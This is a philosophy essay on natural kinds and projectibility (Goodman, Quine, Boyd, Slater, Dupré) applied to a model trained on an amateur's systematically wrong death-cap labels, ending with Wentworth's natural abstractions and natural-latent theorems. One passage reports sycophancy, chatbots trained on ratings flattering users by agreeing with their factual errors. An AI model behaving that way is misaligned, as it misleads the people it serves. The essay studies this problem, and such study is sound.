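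A defender of grue can reply that we describe mechanisms with predicates too. For example, a crystal *grabsorbs* light if someone tests it before 2030 and it absorbs the colours that leave it green, or if nobody tests it before then and it absorbs the colours that leave it blue. Every laboratory test so far supports "emeralds grabsorb light" as well as it supports the usual physics. This restores Goodman's symmetry between the two languages, and appealing to the energy levels of electrons in the chromium doesn't break it, because the grue speaker can redescribe those as well.

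Carl Craver, a philosopher who works on mechanisms, found a related regress in Boyd's account, and Slater develops it in *Natural Kindness* (2014). If two things belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism holds their properties together, we need to know when two mechanisms are of the same kind. If we answer by citing a further mechanism, the same question arises about that mechanism. We could instead say that the two mechanisms have similar parts and activities, but then we first need an account of which parts and activities are similar.

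The regress might stop at kinds that have essences, as elements perhaps do, but Slater doubts that this would always work in biology. Even where it does, it doesn't solve the grue problem. An up quark has spin ½ and charge ⅔, and this combination may be a fundamental law with no mechanism behind it. At that level we have to accept some predicates as projectible without a causal reason.

I think this shows that mechanisms can't solve Goodman's problem without relying on background theory. They do make grue harder to defend, because someone who expects blue emeralds must revise the physics of chromium, and of everything else that physics explains, rather than just change one colour word. Anyone who keeps the usual physics has a good reason to reject grue. Boyd claimed no more than this, since he held that every judgement of projectibility relies on background theory.

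The account helps more with mushrooms. People who disagree about whether to project "death cap" or "has a green cap" can agree on all of physics and chemistry. They can grow the mushrooms, test them for amatoxins and find out which concept predicts the poison.

### Nature or "people in concert"

Boyd attributes to Ian Hacking the objection that if no property is strictly required for membership in a kind, people must decide how much resemblance is enough. He quotes Hacking as writing that "what puts things into a family is not nature but people in concert".

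Hacking replied that he had mentioned that sentence without asserting it, and had attributed it to the linguist George Lakoff. He himself conjectured that a great many *family resemblance* words rely on social factors. This is Wittgenstein's term for words like "game", whose instances resemble one another in overlapping ways but have no feature common to all. Hacking thought names of species were different, and he welcomed Boyd's clusters as the best recent contribution to the theory of natural kinds.

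Boyd answers the objection by arguing that causes, not conventions, unite the properties in a cluster. Nobody decided that mushrooms with a cup at the base, white gills and a greenish cap would often contain amatoxins. People may have to decide what to call a specimen from a population that is splitting in two, but that decision affects only the border of the kind.

Hacking still objected to extending the theory to kinds of people, and he thought the mark of a natural kind was what we can do with it, such as melting, breeding or mining it, rather than its use in induction and explanation.

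### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Craver (2009) raises a harder version of the worry in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*. He argues that even if mechanisms unite the clusters, convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, use examples from psychiatry to show why it matters how we count mechanisms. Boyd's account would seem to imply that researchers should split schizophrenia into two disorders if they found that two different mechanisms produce it, and merge major and minor depression if they found that one mechanism produces both. These decisions are objective only if there is an objective way to count mechanisms.

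Craver doubts that there is. Something counts as part of a mechanism only in relation to what we want to explain, so the mechanism's boundaries can change when we ask a different question. Any two mechanisms will also match if we describe them abstractly enough and differ if we add enough detail. Craver argues that counting only the details that affect the outcome doesn't help, because every detectable detail has some effect and we decide which effects are too small to matter.

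Causes and clusters also don't always match one to one. People can acquire HIV in several ways and end up with the same condition, while late-stage syphilis can develop into quite different ones. Doctors may sort cases by how they began when trying to prevent these diseases, but by what is happening in the body now when trying to treat them.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi tries to avoid the trouble by replacing mechanisms with causal networks. He identifies natural kinds with the highly connected points in a diagram of causes and effects. Onishi and Serpico reply that the same facts allow different diagrams. Suppose that property A produces an effect when it occurs with either B or C. We can draw one point ("A with B or C"), two points ("A with B" and "A with C") or three points (A, B and C). All three diagrams are correct, but they differ in how many points they contain and how many arrows leave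 each point, so they can yield different numbers of kinds.

### A recent defence: diseases

De Canson answers several of these objections for diseases. She argues that if individual diseases are natural kinds, they are homeostatic property clusters, and the mechanism for each is its *pathophysiology*, the process in the body that underlies the disease throughout its course.

In multiple sclerosis, immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that do the same. The damage leaves plaques and disrupts signals along the nerves. This one process explains why patients may lose vision (plaques form on the optic nerve), why brain scans show lesions, why many patients respond to drugs that suppress the immune system, and why disability tends to increase. Researchers don't yet know how the process causes fatigue, which is the most debilitating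 symptom for many patients.

De Canson first considers conditions that seem to be diseases without a mechanism, such as iron deficiency and broken bones, which look like mere states of the body. She replies that low iron on its own often causes no symptoms and isn't a disease. Iron-deficiency anaemia is a disease, but it has a mechanism, in which too little iron leads to too little haemoglobin and so too little oxygen in the tissues. She sets injuries aside because doctors don't normally call them diseases. Her reply about iron is persuasive, but excluding injuries protects the thesis partly by narrowing the word "disease", even though it follows medical usage.

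De Canson leaves Craver's question about where a mechanism ends to the existing literature on which parts belong to a mechanism. She counts it as progress that philosophers of disease can now draw on that literature.

De Canson has a fuller reply about levels of description. In relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, the body repairs some of the myelin and symptoms partly recede between attacks. In the primary-progressive form, this repair never happens. The two forms are one disease with a shared mechanism when described broadly, but two diseases with different mechanisms when described in more detail. De Canson accepts that no fact independent of our interests settles whether they are one disease or two, and argues that none is needed. Doctors sometimes think of a patient as having multiple sclerosis and sometimes as having one form of it, depending on what they need to decide.

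Some groupings remain wrong at every level. If we counted all cases of multiple sclerosis and all cases of heart disease as one "disease", no single mechanism would underlie just those cases. De Canson therefore accepts much of Craver's premise but denies that it makes kinds mere conventions. This seems right for broader and narrower versions of the same disease, but it is less clear that it covers cases where sorting patients by origin gives different groups than sorting them by present mechanism.

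### Stability without mechanisms

Slater argues that Boyd was right about clusters but wrong to require mechanisms, because mechanisms are neither sufficient nor necessary for the stability that induction depends on.

To show that they are not sufficient, he describes a guest room with a thermostat, the textbook example of a homeostatic mechanism. The thermostat keeps the room at a steady temperature only while it has power. If the wiring is unreliable, guests can't count on a warm room, even though the thermostat works perfectly whenever it is on. A robot could switch it back on, but then the robot would have to be reliable too. A mechanism makes a cluster dependable only if the mechanism is itself stable.

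His case against necessity includes two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which look almost identical but don't interbreed. Biologists can make good inductions about the whole genus, yet no exchange of genes holds it together. Much of the similarity may remain from a common ancestor simply because nothing has disrupted it. Reproduction copies traits from parents to offspring, but Slater finds it ad hoc to call reproduction the mechanism, because it also allows the variation that makes species diverge.

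He proposes that a natural kind needs only *cliquish stability*. If five friends usually go about together and you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there as well. For a cluster of properties *K*, the condition is roughly this:

- for many smaller groups of properties *S* taken from *K*, the probability that a thing has most of *K*, given that it has *S*, is high; and
- this would still be true if circumstances changed in any of the ways that matter to the inquiry.

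The second part rules out lucky correlations. In the amateur's woods, for example, green caps are correlated with poison, but that correlation would weaken if death caps became rarer.

The inquiry also determines which changes we can ignore. Slater uses the philosopher Marc Lange's example of the generalisation that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. Lange attributes this to the accidental absence of the type B gene from a small founding population. A slightly different winter twelve thousand years ago might have made the generalisation false. An emergency doctor can still rely on it, because nothing the doctor might do today would change it.

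Onishi and Serpico reply that a stable cluster of *known* properties gives us no reason to expect members to share a newly discovered one. In 2013, biologists reported that a young planthopper, a jumping insect, has tiny gears on its hind legs that synchronize their movement. It would be reasonable to expect the same gears in other young planthoppers of that kind. Onishi and Serpico say we expect this because we think something so complex must have a genetic, developmental or selective cause that the other insects share.

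Slater could answer that newly discovered features of insects have usually turned out to be common to the species, so the pattern of discovery is stable. I think this answers only part of the objection, because a scar on the same insect's leg would also be a newly discovered property, and nobody would expect to find it on the others. We need some idea of how the gears and the scar came about to judge which of them other members of the species will share.

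Causes also connect the stages of one thing. A very young death cap is a white, egg-shaped lump that shares few visible features with the adult. Onishi and Serpico argue that Slater will find it hard to explain why such different sets of properties belong to a single kind, unless he too appeals to the process that leads from one to the other.

In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire concedes more to Slater, accepting that stable clustering is enough for projectibility. But he argues that we also use kinds to explain things and to decide what belongs to them, and that these uses depend on which properties cause which. For example, a polymer consists of long molecular chains. The chains don't pack together neatly, so the material is only partly crystalline, which makes it more rigid. A list of these properties would let us predict one from another without showing which explains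 the rest.

Slater's condition is probably the better test of whether a concept is safe to project, since a cluster can be dependable when nobody knows its cause, or when it has none. But a learner that has seen only one set of woods can't tell from its observations whether a cluster is stable, because it hasn't seen how often the properties occur together elsewhere. Knowing the causes is one of the best ways to judge that, even if a kind can exist without a mechanism.

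### One set of kinds or one for each purpose

John Dupré, a British philosopher of biology, holds that the world contains many overlapping sets of kinds, all of them real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* describes this view, which he calls *promiscuous realism*. Gardeners count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, while botanists place both outside the genus *Lilium*. Dupré considers both classifications equally legitimate, each for its own purpose. Biologists also disagree about how to divide organisms into species, and he thinks more than one of their methods picks out real groups.

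Mushrooms can be grouped in several ways, each of which follows a real causal process and supports inductions that the others do not. The death cap, its white relative the destroying angel, and the funeral bell, a small brown mushroom only distantly related to either, all contain amatoxins. A doctor who treats poisoning has good reason to group them together, because the same poison damages the liver in the same way. A mycologist separates them by descent. An ecologist who studies forests may group the death cap with the edible porcini, since both live in partnership with tree roots, and leave out the funeral bell, which feeds on dead wood.

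These groupings cross one another. The funeral bell belongs to the doctor's group but not the ecologist's, and the reverse is true of porcini, so no finer or coarser description will merge the two classifications into one hierarchy. Multiple sclerosis and its subtypes do form a hierarchy. A patient with the relapsing form has both the subtype and the broader disease, so doctors can move between the two levels without contradicting themselves.

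Onishi and Serpico conclude that nature alone doesn't settle how to classify things, but that once someone specifies a purpose, the world determines how well a classification serves that purpose. They call this pluralism, not relativism. Slater reaches a similar position and adds that kinds differ in how much they depend on our interests. When a category holds up for almost any purpose, as "electron" may, we can reasonably treat it as a fixed and objective part of the world.

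I think Boyd's account supports at most the claim that causal structure rules out most groupings once we know what we want to predict, not that it yields a single set of kinds. For example, "has a green cap" is a poor guide to poison for the doctor, the mycologist and the ecologist alike.

But more than one good concept may remain. Suppose an expert corrected all of the amateur's 1,000 labels. "Death cap" would fit every one of them, and so would "contains amatoxins", because the photographs include no other deadly species. A destroying angel contains amatoxins but is not a death cap, so whether the label should apply to it depends on whether the amateur wanted to identify a species or to keep people from being poisoned. The causes at work in mushrooms don't determine which of these the amateur had in mind.

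## Whether a supervisor's systematic error is also a kind

The amateur's 1,000 labelled photographs are evidence about both the mushrooms and the amateur. Interbreeding and shared genes keep the properties of death caps together, while quite different causes make the amateur's labels regular. Quine's or Boyd's account can single out the true concept for the student only if it favours the regularity in the mushrooms over that in the labelling.

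### What shaped the student's sense of similarity

Quine trusted our inherited sense of similarity because ancestors it misled were less likely to survive and reproduce. A large language model instead acquires its sense of similarity through training. For most of that training, it predicts the next word of human-written text, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the actual next word more likely.

Often the model can do this well only by tracking the facts. Grouping the white form of the death cap with the green one helps it continue a textbook's description of a white death cap. But the model also has to continue forum threads in which one beginner describes a white mushroom and another replies that it looks fine to eat, and it predicts those replies better by tracking what beginners believe (the AI researcher Leo Gao makes a related argument about predicting people). Training that rewards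 both will favour a sense of similarity that can follow either the facts or beginners' beliefs, depending on who is writing.

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) applies Boyd's ideas to language models and reaches a similar view. When people correct their claims against the facts, the corrections leave traces in their writing, and a model trained on that writing can inherit the effects. But propaganda can leave equally lasting traces, even though its writers adjusted it to their audience's response rather than to the facts.

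The strongest case of inherited truth that Reynolds discusses is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its moves changed. Reynolds points out that the list of moves fully determines the position on the board. But a thread in which beginners discuss a mushroom doesn't determine its species.

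Applied to such a model, Quine's argument supports trusting its sense of similarity for predicting what people will write. This gives us reason to expect the model to have both the concept "death cap" and the concept "what a beginner takes for a death cap", but not to expect it to use the first when the labels it is given fit the second.

### The amateur's labels as a cluster

The mushrooms that the amateur calls death caps don't form one of Boyd's clusters, because no biological cause links the green death caps to the green look-alikes. The amateur's acts of labelling are a better candidate for such a cluster.

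When the amateur comes across a green cap, they tend to say "death cap", give the colour as the reason, warn the children not to touch it, and be surprised if an expert disagrees. These responses occur together, and we can explain why. Quine observed that colour dominates human judgements of similarity. The only picture of a death cap in the amateur's field guide shows a green one. The amateur also photographs mushrooms from above, which hides the gills and the cup at the base. Other members of the local mushroom club own the same guide, so anyone who has studied this amateur can predict the other members' mistakes too.

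The error concept is also a more stable predictor of the labels than the true concept. Where death caps are rarer, a smaller share of the mushrooms the amateur labels "death cap" belong to the species, but all of them still have green caps.

Boyd allows kinds that depend on human habits. He holds that any social kind that matters for induction or explanation has the central features of a natural kind, including a definition that we have to discover. A psychologist who studied how beginners identify mushrooms would be making discoveries in this sense.

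Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, draws a narrower boundary. A recession can happen in a society where nobody has the concept of a recession. Money requires people to have the concept of money, though a banknote that falls unseen through the printer's floorboards is still money. A person is a permanent resident of a country only if officials regard them as one. Khalidi thinks that kinds like the first two can be natural kinds, but that the third generally can't, because rules rather than causes connect its properties. A legislature could require permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater, but this would not give sociologists a causal connection to study.

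The amateur's error passes this test. Beginners can rely on colour without anyone noticing, and no rule connects green caps with the label.

Hacking would leave kinds of people out of the theory. He argues that classifications of people "loop back" and change the people they describe. For example, an amateur who is told that beginners identify mushrooms by colour may start turning them over to look at the gills. Boyd replies that our classifications affect people only through ordinary causes, and that these effects do not make it impossible to generalise about things like unemployment and wages. Tsou (2025) accepts that looping happens but argues that it is less common in the human sciences than Hacking suggests.

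Looping does limit how far we can project the amateur's error, because one good lesson could end the error but wouldn't change a death cap's chemistry. But this doesn't help a student whose training labels were all made before the lesson.

A pattern of judgement can be real even when the category people are applying has no members. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Natural kinds* describes Hacking's example of satanic ritual abuse. After a number of reported cases in Britain in the 1990s, an independent commission found no evidence to substantiate any of the charges. If the accusers' judgements followed a pattern, a model trained on them could have learned to predict new accusations quite well, even though the correct answer was "no" in every case the commission examined.

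### Three types of error

Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, argues that projectibility comes in degrees and that nearly every category has some. Even "things heavier than my head" supports a few inferences, though useless ones. Categories range from "tiger" and "water", which are highly projectible, to "discovered on a Tuesday", from which we can infer almost nothing else about a thing. Labelling errors also vary in projectibility. In each row of the table, 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, so the true concept fits 900.

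| Type of error | Example | What else the error helps us predict |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | An expert sometimes hits the wrong key | Roughly how many later labels will be wrong, but not which |
| Arbitrary faults | A spreadsheet flips the expert's label in every tenth row | Labels in other batches that go through the same spreadsheet |
| Systematic errors | The amateur goes by cap colour | The amateur's reasons and reactions, and what other beginners will say |

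Both accounts favour the true concept when the errors are random slips, because slips supply no rival concept to project.

The spreadsheet fault does supply a rival concept, "death cap, but the reverse in every tenth row", which fits all 1,000 labels just as "has a green cap" fits all of the amateur's. Quine would reject it because nobody's sense of similarity groups mushrooms by row number. On Boyd's account the fault has a mechanism, but the mechanism connects the row number to the label and to little else, so there is hardly a cluster. This fault differs from the amateur's error only in degree, since anyone predicting the same spreadsheet's next labels should expect the flips to continue. A student that sees only the photographs can't learn the rule, because the rule depends on the row numbers.

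Neither Quine's account nor Boyd's favours the true concept over the amateur's error. Colour is prominent in human perception and in the text that people write, so Quine's objection to row numbers doesn't apply to it. The error is also connected to reasons, reactions and a shared field guide, which are the kind of connections Boyd looks for.

### Whether the purpose of the inquiry decides

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) describe Boyd's kinds as products of an interplay between our interests in classifying and the way nature is. A defender of the true concept can use this account, because the developers want to identify mushrooms, and "death cap" is a good category for that purpose while "has a green cap" is a bad one.

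This is right about the developers' purpose, but the student would have to learn that purpose from somewhere. Suppose a mycological society wants a model to identify death caps, while a psychologist wants one to predict beginners' mistakes. Both use the same procedure to train a copy of the same student on the amateur's 1,000 photographs and labels. Apart from chance differences between training runs, they will get the same model. It will give them the same answer for a white death cap, and that answer will be wrong for one of their purposes.

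Developers can also convey the purpose by telling a language model to name the species and ignore what a beginner would say. But if the training then rewards the answer "harmless" for white death caps, it pairs the instruction with the amateur's mistakes, and the model may learn to disregard the instruction. The purpose would have more influence if the developers included even a few labels they had checked, since the psychologist would have no use for those corrections.

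### Whether the error concept is more complex

The phrase "what the amateur takes for a death cap" contains "death cap". This suggests that a student can predict the amateur's labels only by first learning what death caps are and then learning how the amateur goes wrong. A student biased toward simple concepts would learn what death caps are and stop there.

The argument works best for a supervisor who mostly applies the true concept. Suppose a mycologist recognises death caps by all their features but wrongly believes that they never grow under pines, and so labels any found there harmless. To predict the mycologist's labels, the student must be able to identify death caps and must also learn the extra rule about pines. The argument is weaker for the amateur, because a student can apply "has a green cap" without knowing anything about death caps.

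Even with the mycologist, the student has to weigh the extra rule against the labels that the true concept fails to predict. One way is to compare how many bits, or yes-or-no answers, each takes to write down. If 100 of the mycologist's 1,000 labels are wrong, recording which ones takes about 464 bits. So a student that looked for the shortest complete description of the labels would adopt the pine rule unless the rule took more than 464 bits. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the list of exceptions takes about 4,680 bits, while the rule stays the same length.

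Random slips don't have this effect, because the student has to list them whichever concept it uses.

Training a neural network only roughly resembles searching for the shortest description, but the comparison shows why simplicity is an unreliable defence against errors that follow a rule. The rule's length also depends on what the student already represents. A language model trained on many beginners' posts may need only a few extra bits to learn "what a beginner would say" instead of "death cap".

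### What the amateur's word refers to

According to a causal theory of reference, what a word refers to depends on what causes people to use it as they do, not on the definition they have in mind. Boyd gives a version of this theory in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). Roughly, a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms typically include ways of recognising at least the easy cases, approximately true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts.

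All of these apply to the amateur's use of "death cap". The amateur recognises most death caps, has learned from the guide that they destroy the liver, and would probably defer to a mycologist. So the term refers to the species, and the amateur has said something false about the white specimens.

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, stresses that Boyd's condition allows for serious error. Boyd thinks, for instance, that Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Thomasson (2003) describes the wider realist view that a causal link to a sample lets us refer to a kind despite ignorance and gross error.

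Boyd's theory therefore explains what makes "death cap" the concept that the amateur is trying to apply, even though "has a green cap" fits the labels better. It is less clear that the output of a student trained on those labels refers to the same species. The labels reflect how the amateur recognises easy cases, but they don't include the amateur's beliefs about livers or deference to mycologists. As the amateur adds more labels, a student that fits them will also apply its output "death cap" more exactly to green caps, but no more accurately to the species. So if this output refers to anything on Boyd's theory, it probably refers to mushrooms with green caps.

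A language model may be better placed, because its training text included the words "death cap" in textbooks and medical reports. Reynolds cites Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a word's history can give it a reference when a language model uses it. If they are right, the model's "death cap" may refer to the species from the start.

Even this wouldn't make the student's answers true. The amateur's word refers to the species, but the amateur still labelled 50 death caps harmless, and a student could inherit the reference and repeat all 50 mistakes. Reynolds argues more generally that a representation can have content even if the system cannot detect and repair a new error.

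Reynolds argues that a system can correct new errors only if it receives information about the target and is checked by something that doesn't make the same mistake. A second amateur from the same club would be a poor check on the first, since both would miss white death caps. A laboratory test for amatoxins could expose the error if someone runs it on a white specimen and uses the result to change the student's answer. Such tests during training would also help, but Reynolds notes that a model trained against a reliable checker can't use that checker afterwards unless someone connects it.

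### Whether explanation favours the truth

Boyd's argument for realism relies on explanation, which may seem to give the true concept a further advantage. Suppose the student tries to explain its labels as well as reproduce them. It would have to explain why a field guide includes a picture of this mushroom, why the amateur is afraid of it, and why 450 of the 500 green-capped mushrooms share a set of features that the other 50 lack. The existence of a deadly species explains all three facts, while "has a green cap" explains none of them.

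Any good explanation of the labels therefore includes both the species and the amateur's reliance on colour. Without the reliance on colour, nothing explains why 50 white members of the species are labelled "harmless". The best explanation thus implies that the next white death cap will be labelled "harmless" too. A student that understands its labels better will also predict the amateur's mistakes better.

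This makes it more likely that the true concept is available to the student, since a student that can explain the labels must represent that concept in some form. But it doesn't show that the student will select the concept, because training still rewards agreement with the amateur.

### When the true concept is partly conventional

Developers also train models on concepts that, unlike "death cap mushroom", depend partly on opinion. For example, they pay people to rate a chatbot's answers and then train it to produce answers that raters would score highly. The true concept here is something like "helpful answer".

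In the extreme case, the supervisor's verdict determines the correct label. Khalidi imagines officials who wrongly believe that an applicant for permanent residence has a criminal record. Their decision usually still determines whether she becomes a permanent resident. A student that reproduced the officials' decisions, including the mistaken ones, would be right about who has the status, though it might be wrong about who has a criminal record.

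The supervisor has less authority than that over most social concepts. Khalidi argues that everyone at a chaotic gathering could agree it was a cocktail party and still be wrong, because it was really a brawl.

"Helpful answer" lies between these cases. If a company's guidelines tell raters to prefer answers of under 200 words, then shorter answers count as better because the company has decided so. But no guideline can make faulty boiler repair instructions work. Laimann (2020) describes some kinds of people as hybrids that consist of a base kind and an associated social status. This description also fits helpful answers fairly well. The base would be answers that serve the person who asked, and the status would be counting as good under the guidelines.

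Ratings are difficult because they mix the two. Suppose raters give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Reynolds treats the resulting flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, as a clear case of a system that accurately tracks the wrong target. This seems right when an answer agrees with a user's factual error, but it is less obvious when the answer merely has a warm tone, which may be part of what makes it helpful. No test can settle how much warmth belongs in the concept of help the way an amatoxin test can settle whether a mushroom is deadly.

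Boyd's theory of reference suggests that if raters lower their scores once someone points out the flattery, their use of "helpful" was tending towards something other than agreement, and the original scores contained an error. Developers can look for such errors by asking raters to reconsider, or by checking later whether the advice worked.

But raters may not converge. When a user asks about the dose of a medicine, some raters may prefer a direct answer, while others prefer advice to ask a pharmacist. As Väyrynen explains, Boyd's theory allows two communities to refer to different properties with the same word if they would still apply it differently without bias. In that case the pooled ratings would have no single true concept behind them, and the developers would have to choose a concept before they could say which ratings were mistakes.

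Hacking's looping effect is also more serious here than it was for the amateur, whose labelling mistakes don't change what makes a mushroom a death cap. People who read thousands of chatbot answers may come to expect their style and rate later answers by it, so a model's early faults could change what people count as helpful.

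## Natural abstractions and the mathematics of shared concepts

Quine and Boyd wrote about human beings, who inherit a sense of similarity and can learn good categories from the sciences. Neither had to ask whether a very different kind of learner would form the same groupings. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it usually would, because the world allows compact summaries that a wide range of learners will find. This is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Wentworth and David Lorell have since proved theorems about when two learners' concepts must match, and the theorems are precise enough to apply to the example of the amateur's mushrooms.

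### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries.

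A gear, for example, is made of a huge number of atoms, but we need only one number, its angle of rotation, to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

Chaos is one reason to expect such summaries. Suppose perfectly elastic balls bounce in a closed box. Uncertainty about where they started grows with every collision, and before long we have no idea where any particular ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so these are all that anyone can use to predict the state of the box much later. Wentworth generalised this in what he calls the telephone theorem, which he explained in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022). In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, information has to travel in steps. Only information that every step preserves almost perfectly can matter at a great distance, because noise destroys the rest.

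This also suggests why learners with different aims might share concepts. A learner that wants to predict or change something far away can use only the information that reaches it. Even someone who cared only about the position of one gas molecule an hour from now could do no better than track the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, because chaos will have made anything else they could realistically measure useless for predicting it.

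Wentworth's evidence for the human part includes how quickly babies learn words. A million black or white dots can form 2^1,000,000 images, and a learner with no bias would have to see nearly all of them with their labels to learn "apple", while babies need only one or two examples. Wentworth agrees with Quine that children must start with a strong bias, but adds that the bias may reflect the structure of the environment, in which case a machine could acquire it too.

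In March 2023, three AI safety researchers published a long critique of this programme. They pointed out that the hypothesis needs a further claim. A learner could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature, or any of infinitely many other mixtures. If all of these were equally natural, a few examples could never show which one a speaker meant. Wentworth therefore holds that natural abstractions are roughly *discrete*, with gaps between them. Two people may know different numbers of words for snow, but their concepts of snow will not differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

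Discreteness would help a student choose between "death cap" and slight variations on it. "Has a green cap" is a different sort of rival because it is a distinct concept that people learn easily, and it may also be a natural abstraction.

### Comparison with Quine and Boyd

| | Quine | Boyd | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why some groupings support induction | Natural selection fitted our sense of similarity to nature | Causes hold the members' properties together | They summarise what one part of the world reveals about other parts |
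| Who should share them | Creatures with a similar evolutionary history | Inquirers with roughly true theories and similar purposes | A wide variety of learners, including AI models |
| How much purposes matter | Survival shaped the first groupings, and science revises them | A great deal | Little, if the learner has wide-ranging aims |
| Whether borders are sharp | Similarity has degrees, but kinds do not | Often not | Often not |

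Wentworth disagrees with Quine most about where the bias comes from. On Quine's account, a creature with a different ancestry could have a different spacing of qualities and still do well in its own surroundings. Wentworth expects the surroundings to push creatures with different ancestries towards the same concepts. He accepts that the senses make some difference, since a learner with a black-and-white camera has little use for "blue". But he expects capable learners to overcome such limits by building instruments, as people did with thermal cameras, and to pick up new natural abstractions when they need them. This resembles Quine's account of science, extended to any sufficiently capable learner.

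Wentworth's view of the borders between categories is closer to Boyd's. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked him about whales, which people used to class as fish. Wentworth replied that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that a whale lies at the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster. Someone who studies the shape of whales' bodies will still learn more from fish. But once biologists could read genomes, classifying animals by descent made more sense for a much broader range of questions, including those about metabolism. Dupré would accept both classifications too, but Wentworth adds a way to rank them, by how many different things each helps us predict.

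Unlike Boyd, Wentworth does not require a mechanism. The temperature of a gas summarizes how its molecules move, and it counts as a natural abstraction whether or not we also call it a cause. This makes his view closer to that of Slater, who asked only that some of a kind's properties reliably indicate the rest. He therefore has the same problem with lucky correlations, such as the one between green caps and poison in the amateur's woods. A learner that has never left those woods may build its summaries around that correlation.

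### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) list several signs that people and neural networks form similar concepts, but they look for conditions that would guarantee a match. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two *observables*, X1 and X2, such as two photographs or measurements taken in two places. Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X1 and X2, but they may explain these observables with different *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to account for observations. For example, "influenza" is a latent variable that accounts for a patient's fever and cough.

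Two conditions determine whether Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable contains the information in hers, whichever latent variable he uses.

*Mediation* means that the latent variable L explains all the dependence between the observables:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)

In other words, X1 tells us nothing more about X2 once we know L.

*Redundancy* means that we can read L off from either observable alone, so that L = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. In practice there will usually be a little doubt, so Wentworth and Lorell also give an approximate version, in which

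H(L | X1) ≤ ε and H(L | X2) ≤ ε.

Here H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and ε is a small number. H(L | X1) is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone who knows X1 would still need to ask to find L.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from the positions and speeds of the molecules in either of two separate chunks of the gas, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from the details of the other. Chaos has destroyed any other connection between them.

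A latent variable can fail by containing too little or too much information. The variable "Is the gas above 50 °C?" is redundant, since we can determine it from either chunk, but it does not mediate. If we know only that the gas is above 50 °C, we can still learn from one chunk at 80 °C that the other is also at 80 °C. The temperature combined with the result of an unrelated die roll mediates, but it is not redundant, because we cannot determine the die roll from either chunk.

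Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier version of the theory, gives the example of two flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The bias explains why the flips are related, but one flip is not enough to estimate it. If the observables are instead two batches of a thousand flips, either batch gives a good estimate, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

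### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if a variable M mediates between X1 and X2, and we can work out a variable R from either X1 or X2 alone, then we can also work out R from M.

M contains all the information that X1 and X2 share. Since R can be recovered from either X1 or X2 alone, it must also be recoverable from M.

The exact version has a short proof. Suppose M did not determine R. Then for some value of M, R could still be either *a* or *b*. Because M mediates, X1 and X2 are independent once we know that value, so X1 could indicate *a* while X2 indicates *b*, just as two independent coins sometimes land differently. But R is redundant, so X1 and X2 always indicate the same value. This contradiction shows that M must determine R.

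The theorem still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. If the observables still share ε_med bits of information once we know M, and if either observable alone leaves at most ε_red bits of doubt about R, then

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Carol flips it a thousand times, then another thousand. Let R be the side that came up more often in the first batch and M the coin's bias. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. R can almost always be inferred from the second batch, except when the coin is close to fair, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias will have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about R.

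### Guaranteed translation

Suppose Alice's concept is a natural latent, such as temperature, and Bob instead keeps a complete record of every molecule in the space between the two chunks of gas. His record mediates between the chunks, and the temperature is redundant, so his record determines the temperature. The same holds for any other latent variable that fully explains how the chunks are related.

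Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X1 as his latent variable, because X1 holds no further information about X2 once we know X1. He could also use X2. If Alice's latent variable has to follow from whatever Bob chooses, it must follow from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If Bob's latent variable is natural too, then his and Alice's variables determine each other, and the two learners have the same concept under different names. Otherwise, the only guarantee is that Bob's variable determines Alice's. For example, Bob's record of the molecules determines the temperature Alice uses, but she can't recover his record from it.

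The theorem does not show that a learner will form a natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that many will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a learner with limited capacity should tend to use it when predicting one thing from another. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so a learner that must handle missing or faulty inputs should tend to keep track of it. Both arguments are plausible, but how strong these pressures are in a real neural network is an empirical question.

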